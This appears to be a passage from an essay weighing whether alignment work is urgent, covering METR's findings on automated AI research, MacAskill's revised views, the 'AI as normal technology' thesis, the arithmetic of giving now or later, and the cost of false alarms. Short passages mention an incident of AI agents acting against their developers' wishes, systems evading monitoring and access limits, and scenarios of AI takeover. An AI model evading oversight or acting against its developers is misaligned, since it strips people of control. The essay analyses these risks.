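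That fits the lower figure for the whole industry, and it would mean the jump need not lead to further jumps. It does not explain OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is measured before a model receives any reasoning training. But we also can't tell from the loss figures how much of that acceleration came from AI's help. Experts had already disagreed about this at a workshop in July 2025. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers saw fully automated research on the way, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

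### What nobody has measured

Even if METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company, several more things would have to happen before one set of values controlled the future or everyone died. Progress would have to keep accelerating. Some AI system, or the people who control it, would have to gain power far beyond the company, and everyone else would have to fail to stop them. Value lock-in would also require the result to last.

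In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep speeding up by itself, and he still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". A twofold speed-up shows that large gains are possible despite a shortage of computing power for experiments. The shortage could still slow progress later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

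There is much less evidence about danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face show that AI agents sometimes do things their developers did not want. This is evidence of misalignment, but a system would need far greater abilities to defeat every human attempt to regain control.

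Speed might itself be dangerous, because institutions do not get faster when technology does. MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine that all the technology of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that the president's advisers would probably have chosen more aggressive actions with only 24 hours to decide. The comparison illustrates the danger, but it assumes the acceleration rather than giving evidence for it.

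Nobody has observed permanent value lock-in. China's imperial system survived in some form for about two thousand years, but it ended. Software could in principle outlast any dynasty, because people can copy it exactly and it does not age, but this is an argument about what could happen. The case for AI peril resembles Ehrlich's case for famine in that both combine good measurements of how fast one thing is growing with guesses about how the rest of the world will respond.

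The guess could still be right without measurements. Nobody had measured the effects of a nuclear war in 1960 either, and it would have been foolish to wait for that data before trying to prevent one.

### How MacAskill revised his view

MacAskill, who made much of the case against the hinge of history hypothesis, changed his mind about AI a good deal between 2019 and 2025. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked about his earlier scepticism in the March 2025 interview, MacAskill said he now took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion soon after it. He had reoriented his research around preparing for both.

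He described two ways of forecasting, usually called the outside view and the inside view. Someone taking the outside view starts from base rates and long-run trends, and would say that a randomly chosen time is very unlikely to be the crucial one and that technology has advanced at a steady pace for a century. Someone taking the inside view studies how the thing being forecast works. In early 2020, she would have noticed that coronavirus cases were growing exponentially and concluded that ordinary life was about to stop, although nothing like that had happened for generations.

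MacAskill had been informally checking which approach predicted better. He thought that certain people he knew who took the inside view had consistently been right about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power, and progress in AI. Some had also bet on their views and earned far higher returns than the market.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. MacAskill said he wished he had done the test more formally, and he chose the examples after seeing the results. Someone who remembers friends' successes more easily than their failures would get the same impression. Profits are harder to misremember than forecasts, but investors tend not to talk about their losses.

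His other reason is stronger because it concerns AI directly. By 2025, models were doing fairly well on benchmarks for machine-learning research, which he called "the crucial ability". Researchers had also documented very fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He concluded that the automation of AI research was "in sight". METR's findings at Anthropic twenty months later suggest that he was right about this. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

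MacAskill was still somewhat cautious. He was "very upfront" that superforecasters do not share many of his new views, and he said only that the next five or ten years are "a special time", which is a much weaker claim than that they are the most influential ever. None of the evidence he cited for changing his mind compares the present with the distant future, so it does little to answer his old objection that later people may have better opportunities and know more. It does support the first two steps of the urgency argument, which do not require that comparison.

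### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative in the same way. But they reject treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

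Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work, each at its own pace. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

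They also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. A very capable model with no access to a bank's payment system can't empty the accounts. On this view, people can control a machine without getting its aims exactly right, by restricting its access, monitoring it, auditing its work and switching it off, as they do with other dangerous technology. If AI takes decades to spread, they will also have time to correct mistakes.

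If they are right, many of the claims that AI will be transformative are true, and most of the claims that it is perilous are exaggerated. Electricity similarly transformed daily life without giving any one group permanent control of the future.

In their follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" does not mean predictable either. They also said that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. Their thesis is about how slowly society changes, so one weak model does little to support it, and a very strong model does not refute it. They are expanding the argument into a book, planned for 2027.

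So far, the economy looks much as they would expect. AI companies' revenue has risen extremely fast, but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, and AI has had no large effect on growth or employment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for AI research itself, where most of the things that slow the spread of a technology are missing. The people who build the models are also the first to use them, their work is largely writing and testing software, and they don't need a regulator's permission to try a new tool. If AI first transforms the laboratories that make it, a model far more capable than today's could exist before most hospitals have adopted the present ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people would still decide how much power to give that model. That depends on whether monitoring and access limits keep working as systems get better at evading them, and on whether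 competing companies are willing to use them.

### Who gains from calling the moment decisive

AI companies have an interest in persuading people that their product will change history. A company about to sell shares can ask a higher price if investors believe it, and Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published its figures on automated coding a few days after filing to go public. An essay in New Left Review argues that technology firms can also get political support and military contracts by presenting winning the AI race against China as an existential challenge for the United States.

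If companies would call the moment decisive whether or not it was, their saying so is almost no evidence that it is (a Bayes factor of about 1). This problem affects general statements much more than measurements, because a false figure can get a company into trouble with investors and regulators. AI companies also publish some things that work against their interests. OpenAI released information that helps its competitors, and Anthropic warned readers that its most impressive number was too high.

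Others in the debate have interests too. Safety organisations raise money by describing dangers, and people who have written books arguing that AI is normal would be embarrassed if they were wrong. Even METR is not wholly independent. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but disclosed that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

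Epoch AI, which does not build frontier models, confirms that models are improving quickly. The best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150, rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 a year later. So people with no stake in AI largely accept that progress is rapid, but they are far more divided about extinction, which most superforecasters still consider very unlikely.

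The historian Adam Tooze thinks that commercial interest makes the situation more dangerous. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) rejects the popular comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project. In his account, greed, junk bonds and improvised financial engineering drive the AI race, whereas the bomb-makers were ascetics wrestling with their consciences. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. If stopping AI development would cause one, governments have a strong reason not to stop it, even if they come to believe the warnings. The money behind AI is therefore a reason both to distrust what companies claim and to expect that people will respond badly if the claims are true.

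Tooze objects more broadly to using history for comfort. He argues that people who feel uncertain look for a precedent and usually choose one that ended tolerably, such as the defeat of fascism or governments' management of the nuclear arms race. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. They rarely state the happy ending, which makes it more consoling, and they forget that the present may have no precedent.

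This is a fair criticism of anyone who lists failed prophecies of doom and infers that AI will be fine. The people who compile such lists live in a world where civilisation survived, so nearly every story available to them ends reassuringly. But some historical analogies are alarming. Commentators also compare the present with the summer of 1914 or the fall of Rome, and Tooze gives no count of which kind is more common. Novelty also does not imply disaster by itself. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had no close precedent, but it ended without a war.

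## What the record implies for acting now on alignment

Someone can think alignment work is worth doing now without thinking this is the most influential time there will ever be. Similarly, a town may build a flood wall this year without believing the next flood will be the worst in its history. The wall only has to do more good than any other use of the money, including saving it for a better wall later.

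When MacAskill first argued against the hinge of history hypothesis, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he still thought it plausible that people should put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hypothesis were true. He thought this whether they gave it a 30% chance or "just 0.1%", because the stakes are so large. His cautious figure for the number of future people is 100 trillion. If there is a 0.1% chance that people today can affect whether those people ever live, and a particular project would then have a one in a million chance (an invented figure) of making the difference, the project saves 100,000 lives on average.

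This arithmetic is fragile because, as MacAskill himself says, nobody has a good theory of how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value. It also compares alignment work only with ordinary charity. Someone who plans to save her money for a century and then spend it on the long-run future hopes to help the same 100 trillion people, so the size of the stakes gives her no reason to hurry. Her choice depends on whether the opportunities now are better than the later ones.

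### The case for waiting

Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than the world economy's growth rate, the investor's share of the economy becomes seven times as large over the same period. MacAskill thinks this gives people who care about the distant future a strong initial reason to save.

He also argues that people in the future will know better how to use the money. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers hardly studied the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's 1984 book. A donor in 1970 who wanted to protect the long-run future would have lacked both. If influence has risen for centuries because knowledge has grown, and knowledge is still growing, people in 2100 should have more influence than people today.

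Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing well and her successor would have an 80% chance. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, even before it earns any interest. This assumes that she trusts her successor's values. A Victorian who cared only about spreading Victorian values would have done better to spend the money immediately. MacAskill does not recommend waiting forever, because learning will eventually slow and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

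Mogensen replies that rising influence is not enough to favour saving. Suppose a pound spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1900, 2 in 1960 and 4 today, and a pound invested at each date did as much good as one spent then. Influence, which counts only direct spending, has quadrupled, yet a donor today has no reason to prefer saving. She has to compare spending with investing at the same date, and MacAskill's history covers only spending.

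Mogensen also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between investment and direct influence. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he treats the chance to shape lasting religious values in 1600 as a possible case of direct influence. If investment meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, people who cared mainly about that future would always be investing and could never choose direct influence instead.

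A grant to train ten alignment researchers may solve nothing itself, but those researchers can train others and will be available whenever the important problems appear. Funding them is a way of acting now that also saves for later, so the argument for waiting is much stronger against a crash programme that spends everything on today's systems than against building up the field.

### When acting now beats saving

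The economist Philip Trammell has modelled the best time to give. As MacAskill describes the basic model, the good done at a given time depends on how much a donor spends, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are. In symbols,

good done = s × x^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

where x is the amount spent, s is the quality of the opportunities (MacAskill's influentialness) and η, here between 0 and 1, measures how quickly returns diminish. If η is 0, doubling the spending doubles the good. If η is 0.5, doubling it gives only 1.41 times as much, so a donor does better to spread her spending over several periods. The model handles the risk of extinction or lock-in separately, by discounting whatever she plans to spend later.

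A simpler calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a donor can fund alignment work now or invest the money for 20 years at 5%, which would give her about 2.7 times as much. The early work does good only if the window for influencing AI closes within those 20 years. If she saves, she will give the money to the best cause she can find at the end, whether or not the window has closed. Let p be the chance that it closes, and let A be how many times more good a pound of early work does in that case than a pound spent in 20 years. Acting now is better if

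p × A > 2.7

The table shows how large A must be for different chances and rates of growth.

| Yearly growth of savings | Growth over 20 years | A needed if p = 50% | A needed if p = 10% | A needed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5-fold | 3 | 15 | 149 |
| 5% | 2.7-fold | 5.3 | 27 | 265 |
| 10% | 6.7-fold | 13 | 67 | 673 |
| 25% | 87-fold | 173 | 867 | 8,674 |

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) gives the last two rates as the low and high ends of the effective altruism community's annual growth. They apply to someone who "saves" by recruiting people, though few movements could grow 25% a year for two decades.

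A could be large because few people work on alignment today. If the good done by an extra pound is inversely proportional to the total already spent, and the field's budget is 20 times larger in 2046, a pound now does 20 times as much good as a pound then, so A is 20. At 5% growth, that would justify acting now at any p above about 13%. But early work may also be badly aimed, because nobody knows what the decisive systems will look like. If nine tenths of it is irrelevant, A falls to 2 and saving is better at every value of p.

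The rule favours saving too much if whatever closes the window also makes the savings worthless, as extinction would. The donor then gets her 2.7-fold return only if the window stays open, so acting now is better if p × A is greater than (1 − p) × 2.7. At p = 50%, A has to exceed only 2.7 instead of 5.3, but at p = 1% the threshold barely changes.

This also limits how long anyone should save. At a 5% return and a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, a fund still grows by about 4% a year on average. At a 5% yearly chance, it shrinks slightly, since 1.05 × 0.95 is just below 1. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned. A 50% chance within 12 years is equivalent to nearly 6% a year. If the arrival of such AI made savings useless, a long-term fund would lose value on average under Ord's forecast, however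 much wiser the next century's philanthropists might be. This is a strong assumption, because money could become more useful once donors can use it to hire thousands of AI researchers.

### Which arrival date to prepare for

The urgency argument usually leads people to prepare for the earliest plausible date. MacAskill and Taylor examine this habit in their paper for Forethought by comparing three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask how much good somebody could do in each, which they call leverage, and leave aside how likely each scenario is.

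The usual case for 2027 is that the problem would be more neglected and the risk of AI seizing power would be higher. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points. But later dates give people longer to build up money, staff and understanding, and preventing a takeover also does more good if the future would otherwise go well:

good done = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover

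They expect events in the 2027 scenario to move very fast, which would make it easier for a handful of people to seize control. They think authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence over AI by 2045. Each of them estimated the value of the future by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values, and avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining. A value of 1 would mean all four were certain.

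| Value of the future if AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which does not change the order.)

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 one only if she could cut the risk by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects could hardly use tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively favour 2045, since humanity is more likely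 to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

The numbers are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor say the ranking could easily have been different if they had made them on another day. Their estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold. The advice also depends on how likely each scenario is, which they set aside. If the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as the 2035 one, that outweighs a factor of 1.5.

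Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that how dangerous someone thinks AI is can also change which arrival date they should prepare for. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in scenarios where AI arrives unusually soon, so prevention is needed there. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive only if AI arrives late, so work that produces results late has the best chance of mattering. Delaney leans towards preparing for fairly early dates, partly because people who wrongly prepare for an early date still have time to change their plans, while those who wrongly prepare for a late one may not. But some slow work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

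In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that people working on AI spread their efforts across many possible arrival dates for transformative AI. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He once thought he had no time to write another book, since one takes about five years to have much effect. But he gave transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

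Ord does not see this as a reason to relax. He thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, while people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists two opposite mistakes: carrying on as usual because nobody knows the date, and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

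### What false alarms cost

If AI arrives late or proves easy to control, people who warned of imminent danger will have raised a false alarm. The direct harm may be small if the warnings only persuaded some researchers to change subject. But listeners may also ignore the next warning, and the best statistics on that effect come from tornado warnings in the United States.

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether false alarms lead to more casualties. They compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false, using a regression to control for other differences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29%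 higher and injuries were 14–32% higher.

In one version of their analysis in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, Sutter and Simmons (2010) calculated a false-alarm ratio for each of almost 21,000 tornadoes, using all the warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months. After they controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength, the time of day and the number of mobile homes nearby, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (about 12 percentage points) raised expected deaths by 10%. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, so a few disasters strongly affect the result.

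In the same analysis, a warning six to ten minutes ahead reduced expected deaths by 51% compared with no warning. If a tornado would kill 100 people without a warning, a well-timed warning would reduce deaths to 49. In an area with the higher false-alarm ratio, it would reduce them to about 54, or to 63 using the largest estimate from 2009. False alarms therefore reduce the benefit of warnings but leave most of it intact.

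Warnings also take up people's time. Sutter and Simmons value the hours that Americans spend under tornado warnings at $3 billion a year, nearly seven times their estimate for tornado deaths. The $3 billion estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone in a warned county stops what they are doing.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people complacent. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people shortly after 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, even though most respondents thought false alarms were rare and their impressions did not match the local record. Only 11% of the households responded, and the researchers urge caution. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern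 states and found that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they issue a warning, but then they miss more tornadoes. They had made this change by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw merit in it. But his 2009 study with Sutter gives little support for the change. The two found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so exchanging one for the other should not save lives.

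A better option was to make the warnings more precise. Until October 2007 the National Weather Service warned whole counties, typically about 1,000 square miles, although the average tornado damages 0.3 square miles. It then began to warn only the area near the storm. In tests, this cut the warned area by 70–75% without leaving out people at risk.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. People in Oklahoma hear many warnings from one agency and can see within the hour whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI come from rival groups, concern something that has never happened, and may go unresolved for decades. People might judge each group separately or lump them all together with Ehrlich and the nuclear scientists. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only a few minutes, while a government that stopped AI development over a false alarm would delay new medicines as well as new dangers.

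### Weighing false alarms against missed turning points

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger is real. It is worth taking at any probability above 1%. Now suppose that a false alarm also makes people respond 10% less to the next true warning, which could otherwise have prevented another 100 units. A false alarm then costs 10 units on top of the precaution, and acting is worthwhile if

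100p > 1 + 10 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 10%. In this example, the loss of credibility matters far more than the cost of the precaution and makes the required probability ten times as high. The cost of crying wolf is therefore a serious objection to alarms about 2% dangers. It is a weak one if the danger is 20%, and also if a missed turning point would be permanent, because after extinction or lock-in nobody could use the credibility they had saved.

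But anyone can make a precaution seem justified by describing a big enough disaster. Ehrlich supported ending food aid to India, which would have killed people because of a false forecast. The more harm a measure would do if the alarm were false, the more likely the disaster must be to justify it. Weak evidence of danger is enough to justify paying a thousand more people to study how AI systems go wrong, but banning a technology worldwide, or threatening war to enforce the ban, requires much stronger evidence.

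### How to argue for urgency

The record of earlier warnings suggests that people who think alignment work cannot wait should make claims that others can check, with dates and probabilities attached, as the Franck Report did with its estimate of three or four years. "A 30% chance by the end of 2028 that AI does most AI research without human help" is much more useful than "we are running out of time". It also helps to say beforehand what it would mean if the date passed without the predicted event. Ord expects some people to dismiss concern about AI when 2027 ends, because the press reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though it was intended as an illustration.

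Each step of the urgency argument needs its own probability. An advocate might give a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives within ten years, a 30% chance that its arrival would then determine much of the future, and a 2% chance that a large research programme would change the outcome for the better. Multiplying these gives 0.3%. A critic who thinks the first figure should be 25% can halve the result without rejecting the argument. Another critic who doubts that the research would work can dispute the third figure, which is difficult if the advocate has offered only a single probability of doom.

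Advocates should also prefer measures that will still be useful if the predicted date is wrong. Better ways to detect deception in AI systems would help with the agents companies already sell, and researchers who prepare for 2027 can continue their work in 2035. Delaney thinks that work on US government policy matters on almost any timeline. A detailed plan for today's models and leading companies could be worthless in ten years, though it might be the most valuable thing to have if AI arrives next year. Someone has to write such plans, but the whole field should not depend on them.

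The main objection to all this is that people ignore hedged warnings. Ord imagines a clever policymaker hearing a broad forecast and concluding, "you have no idea when it will happen". He expects many ministers to pick whichever date in the range suits them. Eugene Rabinowitch chose to scare readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for much the same reason. *AI 2027* told a vivid story, which probably reached many more people than its writers' probability curves did.

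A warning can be uncertain about the date and still be blunt about the danger. Doctors persuade people to stop smoking without telling them when they would have had a heart attack. Molina and Rowland's narrow, testable warning about the ozone layer moved governments to act, though it took thirteen years and the discovery of a hole over Antarctica. People who expect superintelligence within two years can't wait that long, and they might get faster action by sounding more certain than they are. But if superintelligence then takes ten years, they will have to ask the same governments to believe them again.
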